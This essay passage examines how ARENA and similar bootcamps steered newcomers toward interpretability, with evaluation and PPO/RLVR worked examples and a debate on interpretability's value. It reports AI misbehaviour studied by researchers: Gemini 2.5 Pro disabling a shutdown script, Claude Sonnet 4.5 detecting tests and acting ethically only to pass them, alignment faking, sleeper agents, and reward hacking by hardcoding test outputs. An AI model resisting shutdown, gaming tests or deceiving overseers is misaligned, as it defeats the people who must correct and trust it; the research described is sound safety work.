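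Segerie suspected that Distill had fascinated many people entering machine learning. He thought this was harmful because those people went on to make AI systems more capable, but he was writing about the whole field, so this isn't direct evidence about newcomers to safety. A more relevant account comes from a reader of his post who started thinking seriously about interpretability in mid-2023, when the tutorials were easy to find. This reader's biggest early influences were a podcast with Nanda and the writings of Chris Olah, who led much of the early circuits research. The reader listed Segerie's post third, as an opposing view, and didn't mention any exercises. This is only one person's account, but it shows that people who arrived after the tutorials didn't necessarily come because of them.

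New interpretability organisations appeared later still. On the 2025 list, interpretability accounts for four of the 50 entries that began before 2024, six of the 15 that began in 2024, and none of the five that began in 2025, though the year wasn't over. The 2024 increase is roughly what one would expect if people who learned the subject in 2022 and 2023 then looked for somewhere to work. It also fits the possibility that promising results and willing investors arrived at about that time. Several of the new organisations are companies, and the availability of exercises with solutions doesn't explain why investors would choose the field.

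MATS probably has better evidence. It has run since the winter of 2021–22, before TransformerLens was released, and 78% of the 72 people who answered its survey of early alumni were still working on alignment. Applicants have usually had to say which mentors they wanted, so if MATS still has the forms from its first few rounds, it could check how many people asked for interpretability before TransformerLens came out, and whether the number jumped afterwards.

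## How the curricula added evaluations and more reinforcement learning

The bootcamps taught reinforcement learning (RL) from the start and added evaluations later. Redwood Research taught RL in the third week of the first MLAB, in January 2022, and ARENA 2.0 spent seven days on it in 2023, compared with eight on transformers and interpretability. Later curricula had better RL exercises but spent less time on the subject. ARENA first taught evaluations as a full week in September 2024.

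If exercises draw newcomers into a research area, these changes should have affected what newcomers chose to work on.

### Teaching time by topic

Redwood Research's outline for the first MLAB has two items on RL, three on interpretability and none on evaluations. In one RL item, participants programmed two standard algorithms, deep Q-learning and policy gradients, and in the other they applied RL to language models.

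A shorter MLAB in Oxford had a similar balance. Rio P, one of its organisers, advertised ten teaching days for just under ten people. Participants would build a small GPT on the fifth day, then spend three days on transformer interpretability and the last two on RL.

The table leaves out final projects. It counts building a transformer as part of interpretability, as ARENA does.

| Course | Fundamentals | Transformers and interpretability | RL | Evaluations | Training at scale |
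|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLAB in Oxford | 4 days | 4 days | 2 days | – | – |
| ARENA 2.0 (2023) | 5 days | 8 days | 7 days | – | 4 days |
| ARENA 4.0 (2024) | 1 week | 1 week | 1 week | 1 week | – |
| ARENA 5.0 to 8.0 (2025–26) | 5 days | 5 days | 5 days | 5 days | – |
| TARA (2025) | 3 Saturdays | 5 Saturdays | – | 3 Saturdays | – |

Between ARENA 2.0 and 4.0, the share of taught time spent on transformers and interpretability fell from 33% to 25%. Reinforcement learning's share fell from 29% to 25%, and evaluations rose from zero to 25%. The shares have stayed the same since.

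ARENA participants in 2024 could try evaluations without giving up much practice in interpretability. The course grew from four weeks in the third iteration to five in the fourth, and ARENA lists the evaluations week as the new content. Interpretability had probably lost its extra days earlier, when ARENA shortened the course from six weeks to four.

The self-study material is less balanced than the timetable. In *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety*, Kaieda (2026) counted 12 exercise sets on interpretability that August, six on fundamentals, and five each on RL, evaluations and Alignment Science, which ARENA had added as a chapter in 2026. Interpretability therefore made up 36% of the sets.

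Kaieda, who writes for the developer blog of the Japanese company Classmethod, had worked on the first two chapters and hadn't started the other three, which isn't surprising for someone writing a series of articles about interpretability. Someone studying alone, like Kaieda, can skip the material on RL and evaluations, but everyone in London spends a week on each, whatever they came for.

### Why evaluations came late

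In 2023, O'Rourke and McDougall were keen to write exercises on three other subjects: evaluations, scalable oversight, and adversarial attacks together with trojans. Adversarial attacks are inputs designed to make a model misbehave, and trojans are hidden behaviours that someone plants during training. They thought evaluations would suit a coding bootcamp well because the work involves prompting models and writing scaffolding, the code that lets a model use tools and act over many steps.

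Even so, they left all three subjects out of the third iteration, except as options for participants who wanted to replicate a paper. They said they wanted to work more with experts in these areas first, and they feared that high-quality material, if widely available, might help people make AI systems more capable.

The fear makes the most sense for evaluations. To test whether a model can break into a server, a researcher first has to turn it into a competent agent, and a company that sells agents would want the same code. Some readers worried about ARENA's graduates too, and one commented that ARENA seemed to have trained a group of potential capabilities researchers. A participant in ARENA 2.0 replied that there was a good chance they would work on capabilities the following year, because they had struggled to get funding for alignment work. McDougall answered that ARENA had selected strongly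 for people who already knew about alignment, and that every participant had chosen a project related to it.

But the same fear hadn't kept RL out of the course, even though people who can train RL agents are also useful to companies building more capable systems. The shortage of experts therefore seems the better explanation for the delay, though O'Rourke and McDougall may also have seen less harm in RL exercises because good RL tutorials already existed elsewhere.

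Neither reason implies that they thought these subjects were less important than interpretability. Interpretability had a head start because Nanda had already written open-source material that McDougall could turn into exercises. This supports part of the ease explanation. Newcomers found more exercises on interpretability partly because people were available to write them, not only because course authors had compared the areas and ranked interpretability first.

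Later additions also depended on who could write them. ARENA 4.0 had a new team, and Chloe Li and James Hindmarch designed the curriculum. In 2026, McDougall wrote the Alignment Science chapter, David Quarel, the head teaching assistant, wrote the new RL material, and Hindmarch wrote a unit on AI control. McDougall would also like exercises on training model organisms, but he doesn't plan to write them soon, so he has asked for volunteers.

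By 2024, there was also better software for teaching evaluations. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) released Inspect, an open-source library for writing and running evaluations, in May, so ARENA's curriculum writers could build exercises on it that September. They also thought evaluations had become a crucial field.

### Writing an evaluation

ARENA's evaluations week begins with threat modelling, which means describing step by step how a system could cause harm. For example, a coding assistant that hides its mistakes would cause harm only if it noticed that its program fails, told the user that the program works, and escaped detection until someone relied on it.

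A participant can use this account to decide what to measure. She wants to measure the second step, but only in cases where the first has happened. An assistant that says a broken program works because it never noticed the fault is incompetent, which is a different problem.

For example, she might write a question in which the assistant has run its program and seen two of the ten tests fail. The user is about to send the program to a client and asks whether everything is fine. Should the assistant (A) say yes or (B) mention the two failures?

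She needs many such questions, so she writes a program that prompts a language model to generate them. She gives the model a few good examples and requests more, changing the setting each time. Her program can then use a model to grade every question for clarity, and discard the worst. She should still read a sample herself, because generated questions tend to resemble each other, and some make the honest answer so obvious that a model could detect that it was being tested.

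She runs the questions with Inspect, which divides an evaluation into a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset contains the questions and their target answers. The solver gets an answer from the model, and can do so by just sending the question, prompting the model to reason first, or letting it use tools over many steps. The scorer grades the answer against the target. It only has to match letters for multiple-choice questions, but it may use another model to grade free text.

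Because the parts are separate, she can change one and keep the others. To test whether reasoning makes the assistant more honest, she runs the same dataset and scorer with two different solvers.

Suppose the assistant answers honestly on 60 of 100 questions. If the questions are independent, the standard error of the score, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance from one set of questions to another, is

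√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.049

where p is the score and n is the number of questions. That is 4.9 percentage points, so a 95% range runs from about 50% to 70%. Since a model that picked A or B at random would average 50%, the assistant has done only slightly better than guessing.

If a second model scores 66% on another 100 questions of the same kind, the standard error of the difference is about 6.8 points. That is larger than the 6-point gap, so she can't conclude that the second model is more honest. She would need 2,400 questions to get the standard error of one model's score down to one point.

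Even this is too optimistic if some questions repeat others. Suppose her 100 questions are 25 questions in four wordings each, and the assistant always gets all four wordings right or all four wrong. Then she has only 25 independent results, and the standard error doubles to 9.8 points.

Participants in ARENA 8.0 wanted more guidance on these matters. A course could teach the calculations in an afternoon. It is harder to teach someone to tell whether her questions measure dishonesty at all, because she has no known answer to check against.

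Later in the week, participants build agents and test them on tasks. After teaching the week once, ARENA decided to spend less time writing prompts by hand and more on agents and the software for running evaluations. For the sixth iteration, it rebuilt the agent exercises in Inspect, which it by then considered the industry standard.

### One update with PPO

The reinforcement learning chapter of ARENA 2.0 started with basic theory and problems simple enough for the program to store a value for every situation in a table. It then covered deep Q-learning, in which a neural network replaces the table, and proximal policy optimisation, which participants needed for the final topic, reinforcement learning from human feedback.

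In RL, a policy gives a probability to each possible action. For a language model, the actions are the possible next tokens. A simple policy-gradient program tries some actions and makes those that turned out better than expected more probable. Collecting experience takes time, so programmers like to update the policy several times on the same batch of experience. After a few updates, the policy may have changed so much that the old batch is a poor guide to how the new policy will perform. PPO reduces this danger by removing the incentive to change the policy a lot based on one batch.

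Let r be the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Let A be the advantage, which is how much better the result was than expected. With the usual setting, PPO tries to increase

min(r × A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) × A)

where clip replaces any r below 0.8 with 0.8 and any r above 1.2 with 1.2.

Consider a model that can only answer yes or no. It computes a score s and answers yes with probability p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). At first s is 0, so p is 0.5. The model answers yes, and the result is 2 points better than expected, so A = 2. Before the first update, the old and new policies are the same, which means that r = 1 and the clip has no effect. The objective is

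(p / 0.5) × 2 = 4p

and its slope with respect to s is 4p(1 − p), which equals 1 when p is 0.5. With a step size of 0.5, the program raises s from 0 to 0.5. The probability of yes rises to about 0.62, and r to about 1.24.

When the program processes the same example again, r × A is about 2.49 and the clipped version is 2.4. PPO uses the smaller number, 2.4. Raising s further wouldn't change that number, so the slope is zero and this example has no more effect on the model.

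Clipping still let the first step take r past the limit of 1.2. Once r is past the limit, clipping only stops an example from pushing the policy further in the direction that raises its own objective. If the answer had been worse than expected, with A = −2, and other examples had pushed r up to 1.24, the smaller number would be the unclipped −2.49, which still has a slope, so PPO could bring the probability back down.

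Participants can check this arithmetic on paper, and they can check the finished program by seeing whether its game score goes up. After ARENA 2.0, O'Rourke and McDougall added exercises that use PPO to play Atari games and to control simulated bodies in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. So RL has known answers and visible progress, as interpretability does, but its feedback is less clear. An RL program with a bug often learns a little anyway, and a correct one may fail because of a badly chosen setting, so the learner can't tell from a flat score what went wrong.

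### From a reward model to a checker

In RLHF, the reward comes from a reward model, a second neural network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. It gives each new answer a score, and PPO makes high-scoring answers more likely. Participants in ARENA 2.0 had wanted to understand this process better, so O'Rourke and McDougall planned to have later groups build more of it from scratch.

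RLVR replaces the reward model with a checker. If the question is "What is 17 × 24?", the checker compares the model's final number with 408 and gives a reward of 1 or 0. If the task is to write a program, the checker runs the program on some tests. The rest of the training can stay the same.

Suppose the model tries the multiplication eight times and gets it right twice, for an average reward of 0.25. One common method uses this average as the expected result, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. The clipped objective can use these numbers directly. If all eight attempts were right, or all were wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question. A learner who builds this therefore has to choose questions that the model gets right only some of the time.

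A checker takes little compute to run, and a model can't raise its score by sounding confident, as it sometimes can with a reward model. But a checker only works when a program can verify the answer, and nobody has a program that can verify whether a reply was kind. The model may also exploit a weak checker. If three tests decide the reward, a program that just returns the three expected outputs passes them all.

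In its sixth iteration, in autumn 2025, ARENA tried some exercises on training reasoning models and found that participants generally liked them. Quarel's RLVR material followed in 2026 and brought the RL week closer to current research.

RLVR is also mainly a way to make models better at mathematics and programming, so it is the sort of subject that might have worried O'Rourke and McDougall in 2023. By 2026, ARENA was instead stressing that AI safety techniques can become obsolete within months and that the course has to keep up. The earlier fear seems to have weakened somewhat, perhaps because so much about training models was already public.

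### What the 2026 exercises involve

RLVR was a small part of what ARENA called its "biggest ever expansion", which it completed shortly after the seventh iteration. McDougall described eight of the new exercise sets in *New ARENA material*. Each takes one or two days. Three belong to the interpretability chapter:

- In the set on linear probes, learners replicate *The Geometry of Truth*, in which Marks and Tegmark found that a model's activations for true and false statements fall into clearly separate groups. They also replicate an experiment by Apollo Research on detecting deception.
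- An activation oracle is a language model that can answer questions about another model's activations. Learners write the code that feeds the activations in, and use the oracle to find out how two versions of a model differ.
- An attribution graph is a map of how a model's internal features affect each other and the final answer on one input. Learners calculate the strength of each connection, remove the weak ones and then try a library that does all this for them.

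ARENA's topic lists had included linear probes since at least 2024, so that set extended an existing subject.

The other five sets make up the Alignment Science chapter. One is about emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad behaviour, such as giving harmful medical advice, makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Another covers experiments in which models resisted being shut down or pretended to share their developers' aims. Learners change details of these experiments to find out whether the model was misaligned or had just misunderstood.

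In the set on reasoning models, participants delete one step of a model's written reasoning, let the model continue from there many times and measure how often the final answer changes. They also examine the model's attention during the important steps. In another set, they look for a direction in the model's activations that distinguishes its usual assistant character from more fanciful ones, then limit how far the model can drift along it. In the last set, they build an investigator agent, a model that holds long conversations with another model and tries to provoke bad behaviour.

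Six of the eight exercise sets in ARENA's new chapter still give practice in looking inside models. Three are on interpretability, and the sets on emergent misalignment, reasoning and character all involve reading or changing activations. ARENA broadened its range of safety problems, but a newcomer who works through the chapter will also become better at interpretability.

The expansion changed the material more than the timetable. ARENA 8.0 kept the same five-week plan, with no separate week for Alignment Science. That chapter alone would take five to ten days, and participants told ARENA that some of its exercise sets were too long for a single day, so most of them probably did only part of it. Counting the new exercise sets would therefore greatly overstate how much more a participant in London practised.

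Some of the new exercises are also less predictable than the older ones. In the emergent misalignment set, the learner gets a failed attempt to change the model's behaviour by adding numbers to its activations, and she has to work out what went wrong inside the model. She practises doubting a result, which she has little need to do when she is looking for a stripe she knows is there.

McDougall now suggests that more learners let AI tools write some of the code and write only the parts that seem worth doing themselves. Kaieda did the interpretability exercises with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and used it to set up extra experiments. If AI can write the first version of an experiment in any area, a ready notebook should matter less than in 2022. McDougall thinks tested notebooks still save people time fixing broken software and help them spot mistakes that a coding assistant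 might hide.

### What other bootcamps kept

ARENA's material has spread well beyond London. ML4Good asked to use parts of it in 2023, though O'Rourke and McDougall don't say which parts. They also heard from several organisers of effective altruism groups in Europe and from people planning an interpretability programme in Southeast Asia. That last group had already chosen interpretability, so interest in the subject was one reason the exercises spread, though it may also have resulted from them.

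In Australia, TARA taught roughly one day of ARENA's material each Saturday. All of it would have taken 25 weeks, so the organisers had to choose what to include. They gave five of the 11 taught weeks to transformers and interpretability, three to evaluations, and none to reinforcement learning.

The Oxford MLAB also had less time than the original MLAB, so it dropped several topics, including training on many processors and building BERT, an older language model. It kept interpretability and RL, but gave interpretability an extra day.

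Both courses gave interpretability more time than RL, though two courses aren't enough to establish a pattern. A short course has to cover transformers first, and once participants have built one, interpretability is the easiest next step. Participants have to learn RL theory before they can apply RL to a language model. Evaluations need less preparation, which may be why TARA kept them. If other organisers reason the same way, shortened versions of ARENA will spend a larger share of their time on interpretability than the original does.

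Since autumn 2025, the shortened versions have mattered more. ARENA decided that helping people who study elsewhere, including in what it calls "ARENA satellites", was worth more than making further small improvements to the London course. Courses elsewhere may eventually teach many more newcomers than ARENA can fit into its office.

### Whether newcomers' choices moved too

Segerie reported that 14 of the 16 final projects at ARENA 2.0 were about interpretability, although participants had spent almost as long on reinforcement learning (RL). But the RL exercises were weaker then and mostly weren't about safety. ARENA had fixed much of that by 2026, so a rise in RL projects from then on would be more informative than the ARENA 2.0 figures.

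The natural comparison for evaluations is between projects from before and after autumn 2024, but ARENA doesn't seem to have published a breakdown by topic for the later cohorts. TARA, which taught evaluations, lists seven example projects from spring 2025. Two are about evaluations. One added tests to Inspect Evals, a public collection for the Inspect library, and the other measured how accurately models assess their own abilities. Most of the others used interpretability, including one on OthelloGPT, a model from the exercises. None of the seven was about RL, which TARA hadn't taught.

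This is what the ease explanation predicts, but these are examples from a longer list, and TARA doesn't give the number of projects of each kind. One example, a project on emergent misalignment, counts against this explanation because ARENA published its exercises on that subject about nine months later. At least one newcomer or pair had found a topic through the research itself, although they used skills they had probably practised on the course.

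Some bootcamp projects still involve interpretability. MINT's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes one by Julius Kamp, a participant in ARBOx4, a bootcamp run by the Oxford AI Safety Initiative. Kamp gave Google's Gemma 3 27B model 50 neutral sentences and 50 concepts. He told the model either to think about a concept or not to think about it, collected 5,050 outputs and looked for the concept in the model's activations. He found that the model could strengthen a concept on request much more reliably than it could suppress one. Kamp examined the model's internals and also measured what it could do, so the project could count as both interpretability and an evaluation. A tally that separates the two would miss this overlap.

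Even a clear rise in evaluations projects after 2024 would be hard to interpret, because ARENA added its evaluations week partly in response to a change in the field that newcomers could also see. ARENA again followed the field when it rebuilt its agent exercises around a library that professionals already used.

The job market also changed. The British government founded AISI in November 2023, between ARENA 2.0 and 4.0, and it soon began hiring people to test models. Apollo Research was also growing. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo, has given a careers talk to every ARENA cohort since the fifth, and AISI staff gave talks to the first three of those four. A participant might therefore write evaluations one week and hear from people who hire evaluators the next. If she then applied to Apollo, it would be hard to tell whether she did so because of the exercises or because a job was open.

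Comparing TARA's projects with those of ARENA 5.0 would avoid some of these problems, because both groups finished in May 2025 and only the ARENA group, in London, had studied RL. If ARENA published that cohort's project topics and several were about RL, that would be fairly good evidence that exercises influence what newcomers try first, although researchers in the London office could also have suggested those topics.

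## Whether interpretability deserved so many newcomers

Evidence about why newcomers chose interpretability can't settle whether the field deserved so many of them. Those who thought it was important could have been wrong, and those who came for the exercises could have chosen the right field by luck.

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Segerie argued that interpretability was a poor way to catch deceptive models, yet he wrote that catching them was generally people's main reason for doing it. This is useful evidence about their motives because Segerie was a critic of the field and had nothing to gain by crediting them with a serious one. But he was describing the whole field, and some newcomers may have learned this reason only after they had started.

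### The case for the field

Nadeau and colleagues hoped to tell an honest model from a deceptive one that behaves identically in training. Because the two models give the same answers, they get the same score on any measure based on those answers, so training can't favour the honest one. But they arrive at their answers differently, so a researcher who could read their internal computations might tell them apart.

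The logic is sound and gives a reason to try interpretability, but it doesn't show how likely interpretability is to work. Testers may still expose the deceptive model by asking questions that never came up in training. A researcher who looks inside also has to recognise which differences matter, since two honest models can differ internally in many harmless ways.

In a reply to Segerie, AI safety researcher Richard Ngo made a broader case for interpretability. He called it the clear best bet for a principled understanding of how deep learning works, and thought this was enough to recommend it. He argued that people can rarely predict how a scientific breakthrough will be useful. Nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before knowing what it was, and Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy on practical grounds.

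Not everyone who defended the field accepted this reason. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, replying to the same post, said that he liked principled understanding but wouldn't do basic interpretability research to get it. He hoped for new tools that other safety methods could use. For example, two AI systems might debate a question in front of a judge, with each criticising what the other was internally "thinking about" as well as what it said. Shah admitted it was unclear how much this would add to ordinary cross-examination.

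Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, also replying to Segerie, thought mechanistic interpretability would be useful only if it met very ambitious goals. Researchers would need to be able to pick almost any part of a model at random and explain about 90% of what training had achieved there. He estimated that explaining a model with a trillion weights would take at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. Existing explanations usually performed worse than much smaller models, even though researchers had picked favourable cases. He saw a clearer use for methods that start with high-level questions about a model instead of building up an account from its smallest parts.

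A 2023 dialogue, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, opens with a similar view. The first speaker thought current work was very far from useful, but that it was hard to be confident a new field would fail.

It was therefore reasonable at the time for some newcomers to work on interpretability as a long shot, but that didn't imply that most of them should.

### Segerie's objections and the replies

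Segerie thought people could probably achieve any of interpretability's goals better without it. If DeepMind announced that it had discovered deception in a model, he would expect the discovery to have come from ordinary prompting. His recommendations included tests for dangerous capabilities, technical work to support regulation, and research on adversarial attacks.

He also doubted that deception would be visible inside a model. He quoted Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, who compared a deceptive model to a factory cleaning robot. Just as the robot doesn't need a plan for a jungle, a model that has never had a chance to seize power doesn't need a plan for seizing it. The model may work out what to do only when the chance comes, in which case a researcher who searches its activations beforehand will find no plot.

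Labelling every feature inside a model would also not be enough to tell whether the model is dangerous. If a researcher finds a feature that responds to pictures of guns, the model may be dangerous, or it may just be able to recognise a gun.

Hubinger drew a different conclusion from his example, replying that the methods Segerie preferred looked even harder to him. A model that reasons in writing, for instance, doesn't have to write down its deception in a form people can read. If he was right, the weaknesses of interpretability were no reason to send newcomers elsewhere.

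Shah objected that some of Segerie's arguments applied to any attempt to build an aligned model. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher who was considering doing more interpretability work, read Segerie's post to see if he would change his mind, and he mostly didn't. He thought much of the post amounted to a complaint that existing work was unimpressive, which was a reason to do better work. He still wanted everyone choosing between interpretability and other areas to read the post.

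Ngo disagreed strongly with Segerie's reasoning but largely conceded the point about newcomers. He said that people were "probably overweighting" interpretability, though he relied on Segerie's counts of junior researchers' projects. As a defender of the field, he had little reason to say this unless he believed it.

A later reply in the same exchange, apparently also by Ngo, gives the plainest version of the importance explanation, which is that so many people worked on interpretability mainly because they saw no alternative that looked as promising. He thought the best remedy was for someone to explain clearly in writing why other directions were worth pursuing. O'Rourke and McDougall had wanted to address the same imbalance by writing exercises.

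Neither had asked newcomers. A person may see no promising alternative because she has examined the other areas and found them worse or, as Nanda warned, because she has never thought about them.

The alternatives to interpretability were underdeveloped at first. Segerie later wrote that benchmarks for dangerous capabilities hadn't really existed when he recommended them. The field of evaluations still had to be built in 2022, so a newcomer's decision to pass it over then is easier to defend than the same decision in 2026.

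### What Segerie withdrew

About a year and a half after the post, Segerie graded his claims one by one. He thought he had probably been wrong that interpretability could do more harm than good, and wrong that useful results would be too dangerous to publish. He also admitted that he had dismissed the real value of understanding how models work.

Two results had surprised him. One was the success of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features, ideally ones a person can understand. The other was Anthropic's finding that simple probes could catch "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. The probes generalised better than he expected, but he wanted to know whether they would work on a model that nobody had deliberately trained to be harmful.

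But he kept his view of the priorities. He couldn't name one mechanistic interpretability technique that beat more conventional methods at a practical goal on a realistic task. He thought the circuit for the two-names task was still roughly the most interesting one anyone had found in a language model. The first major demonstrations of deception had come from studying behaviour. He was very happy that ARENA, MATS and ML4Good had diversified what they taught.

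His review also reports that in his own courses, fairly unpolished introductions to interpretability engaged students more than carefully prepared sessions on AI risks and possible solutions. He admitted, with some shame, to scheduling interpretability early to catch their attention. His experience fits enjoyment as the main motive better than it fits polished exercises, since the introductions were rough, or importance, since the sessions on risk were less engaging. But this evidence comes from one teacher's classes, and students who are engaged for a week may not go on to choose interpretability as a career.

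### Streetlight interpretability

Shlegeris worried that Redwood was choosing behaviours because they were easy to explain. In the REMIX announcement by Nadeau and colleagues, he called such research "streetlight interpretability", after the mistake of searching only where the light is good.

GPT-2 Small does the two-names task with something close to a simple algorithm, but Shlegeris suspected that this was unusual. When Redwood looked at how the model chooses between "is" and "was", the choice seemed to depend on a huge number of small effects. He guessed that most of what language models do is more like this, and it wasn't obvious how to apply existing techniques to such behavior, or even what a good explanation of it would be.

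Even in the easy case, the model could still do the task surprisingly well after the Redwood researchers removed the influence of the circuit they had found, because other attention heads changed their behaviour to compensate. The researchers didn't know how or why.

Shlegeris had still learned something from each new example, but he thought it plausible that the benefit would fall off after about ten more projects. REMIX alone could have completed that many. By the following summer, Shah was somewhat less excited about working out by hand how a model performs an algorithmic task. These projects still produced some general lessons, but they all used the same well-tested techniques.

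The streetlight problem is worse for beginners because behaviours that are easy to explain also make good exercises. A learner who has solved two such exercises has seen interpretability succeed on cases that other people chose because it works on them. She may then overestimate her chance of explaining a behaviour that nobody has selected this way. Her belief that interpretability is tractable, and so a good use of her time, would come partly from the course's choice of exercises.

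### The pragmatic turn

By the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, one of the field's leading teams, had reached a similar verdict. It announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models, partly because it was disappointed with the progress of such work, including its own. Most existing techniques struggled with the behaviours that now mattered, which involved large models, long written reasoning and many actions in a row.

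*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends choosing a goal that matters for safety, then a measurable task to track progress toward it. It advises researchers to start with the simplest methods, including ones that don't look inside the model, and to develop complicated ones only if these fail.

The team drew this lesson partly from its work on SAEs in 2024. It had spent much of the year improving how accurately SAEs reconstructed a model's activations, without knowing how useful a given improvement was. It learned more from practical tests. For example, it predicted that a classifier built on SAE features would work better on unfamiliar data, and this was mostly false. SAEs were still good at finding things nobody had thought to look for.

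The best evidence for the new approach came from Anthropic. In its alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to 0%, but the model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to this awareness and subtracted it, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, used the case to argue for simple methods, since this kind of steering had worked better than more complex methods.

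This is close to the situation interpretability's defenders described in 2022. A model looked safe in tests, and researchers intervened on its internals and learned something the tests had missed. One possible flaw is that the subtracted direction also contained something related to misalignment, and removing it caused the bad behaviour. DeepMind's team considered this and thought it unlikely.

The original argument has held up better than much of the work newcomers did because of it. Steering Sonnet 4.5 did not require tracing a complete circuit. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become a big convert to probes, which he called really simple and really boring but effective. He also said he wanted a portfolio of methods.

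Researchers could sometimes explain a model's behavior without studying its internals. When DeepMind's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down, they read the model's written reasoning and found that two conflicting instructions had confused it. Once the team made clear in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied.

The turn had critics on both sides. One commenter, evidently Dan Hendrycks, thought the disappointment had been entirely foreseeable and blamed a culture of "genius worship" for the approach's long dominance. Hendrycks had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of research problems in AI safety. If the commenter is right, many people sincerely believed interpretability was important because someone they admired believed it.

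Ngo made the opposite objection. He thought that asking how each project will make AI safer steers people away from important science, and compared it to requiring Newton to predict the uses of mechanics before inventing it. Another commenter answered that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. DeepMind's team accepted that undirected research might produce the biggest breakthroughs, and wanted part of the field to keep doing it. But the team expected too much of the field to do this kind of research because so many researchers find it appealing.

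Yogesh argues in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* that the compromise may fail at both of its aims. Researchers who work with a model's internals take on extra work, then have to beat easier methods that ignore those internals. The projects that survive will be those that improved a metric, whether or not they helped anyone understand the model better.

Yogesh's example is NLAs, a newer method in which one language model describes another's activations in words. Its developers warn that the describing model could report things the activations don't contain. A safety team that relied on it might read about a deceptive thought that never occurred. He has a similar concern about activation oracles, which ARENA began teaching in 2026, because they also give useful answers without a mechanism that anyone can check.

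DeepMind's team had partly anticipated the objection. A measurable task can also test understanding, as when one group trains a hidden goal into a model and another has to discover it. But researchers under pressure to show results may not keep choosing such tasks.

### Do the skills transfer?

Even if interpretability had too many newcomers, it could still have been a good place for them to start. If they learned skills useful elsewhere, the surplus would do little lasting harm.

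Nadeau and colleagues promised REMIX applicants skills valuable for machine learning research in general. Three years later, a Google DeepMind team reported that interpretability researchers' skills, tools and tastes transfer well to neglected problems outside classic interpretability. The later claim is better supported because the team had moved to such problems itself. But its members were experienced researchers with access to frontier models, so their success doesn't show what a beginner learns from a month of working with toy transformers.

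Some individuals have also moved away from mechanistic interpretability. *Why I’m Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability* describes a researcher's move to more empirical safety work because mechanistic interpretability had been disappointing. The researcher still wanted to know how powerful systems think, and valued low-level results, such as how a model does modular addition, only if they helped with that. Segerie left to work on safety policy and co-founded an organisation. Both cases show that people who start in interpretability can move to other safety work, but not that interpretability prepared them better than another start would have.

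In ARENA 8.0's surveys, 18 of the 26 participants mentioned machine learning skills and knowledge when asked about the most valuable things they had gained. Participants' average confidence in building a small transformer from scratch rose from 6.6 to 9.2 out of 10, and their confidence in identifying circuits rose from 4.3 to 7.9. Knowing how to build a transformer is also useful for designing evaluations or training models, while identifying circuits is a much more specialised skill.

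These are self-ratings from a course that also taught RL and evaluations, but they suggest that people learn many of the transferable skills early, while building the model. That is a better argument for teaching everyone a week of interpretability than for making it the subject of nearly every final project.

A beginner who spends a month on evaluations also learns to design experiments, write software and doubt her results, and these skills transfer too. The defence justifies starting so many people in interpretability only if the skills they learn there transfer better, and nobody seems to have compared the two.

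### Should beginners go where progress is possible?

A person may do more good by making real progress on a slightly less valuable problem than by making none on the most valuable one. This was part of the argument for joining REMIX in 2022, when the field was small.

Some beginners progressed quickly. Joseph Bloom started the work in *Decision Transformer Interpretability* as his ARENA capstone project. He studied small transformers that learn to solve RL tasks, and hoped that understanding their circuits might lead to insights for alignment. By the summer of 2023 he was co-mentoring a project at ARENA 2.0. His case is good evidence that a newcomer could soon do research and help others do it, but weaker evidence that the research made AI safer. It also shows how one cohort's interest in interpretability could pass to the next.

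Crowding weakens the argument. The imaginary newcomer picked interpretability because a one-in-two chance of a result worth 8 gave her an expected value of 4, compared with 2.5 for evaluations. If so many others are doing similar projects that one more result is worth only 4, the expected value of interpretability falls to 2, and she should switch to evaluations even though interpretability is still the easier field. The two fields are equally good choices for her when an interpretability result is worth 5.

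She may also have overestimated her chance of success. If she based her estimate on exercises with known answers, and her true chance on a new problem is one in five, her expected contribution falls to 1.6 even without crowding. She might still finish a project and publish it, but according to Google DeepMind's team, it is easy to do research that doesn't make real progress.

The numbers are invented, but both corrections became more important as the field grew. Wiblin says it went from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years. Meanwhile, beginners gained other areas where they could make progress. More capable models let researchers study new questions through experiments, and DeepMind's team points out that simple methods such as prompting need less computing power and often work on new problems that nobody has properly tried.

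The team no longer counts toy models or GPT-2 Small among the settings where it expects exploration to be useful. It says great projects are still possible there, but holds them to a higher standard because the findings may not apply to frontier models. Learning on GPT-2 and then staying to do research on it was a reasonable choice for a newcomer in 2022, but needs a much stronger case in 2026.

Only one of the 26 ARENA 8.0 participants asked whether the course should emphasise interpretability less. ARENA said it took the feedback on the interpretability week seriously and was considering how to improve it, but did not commit to cutting it. The week also teaches probes, which the pragmatists recommend, so reducing its hours would give participants less practice with them. There is a stronger case for cutting the older circuit exercises that go beyond what participants need to learn how a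 transformer works.
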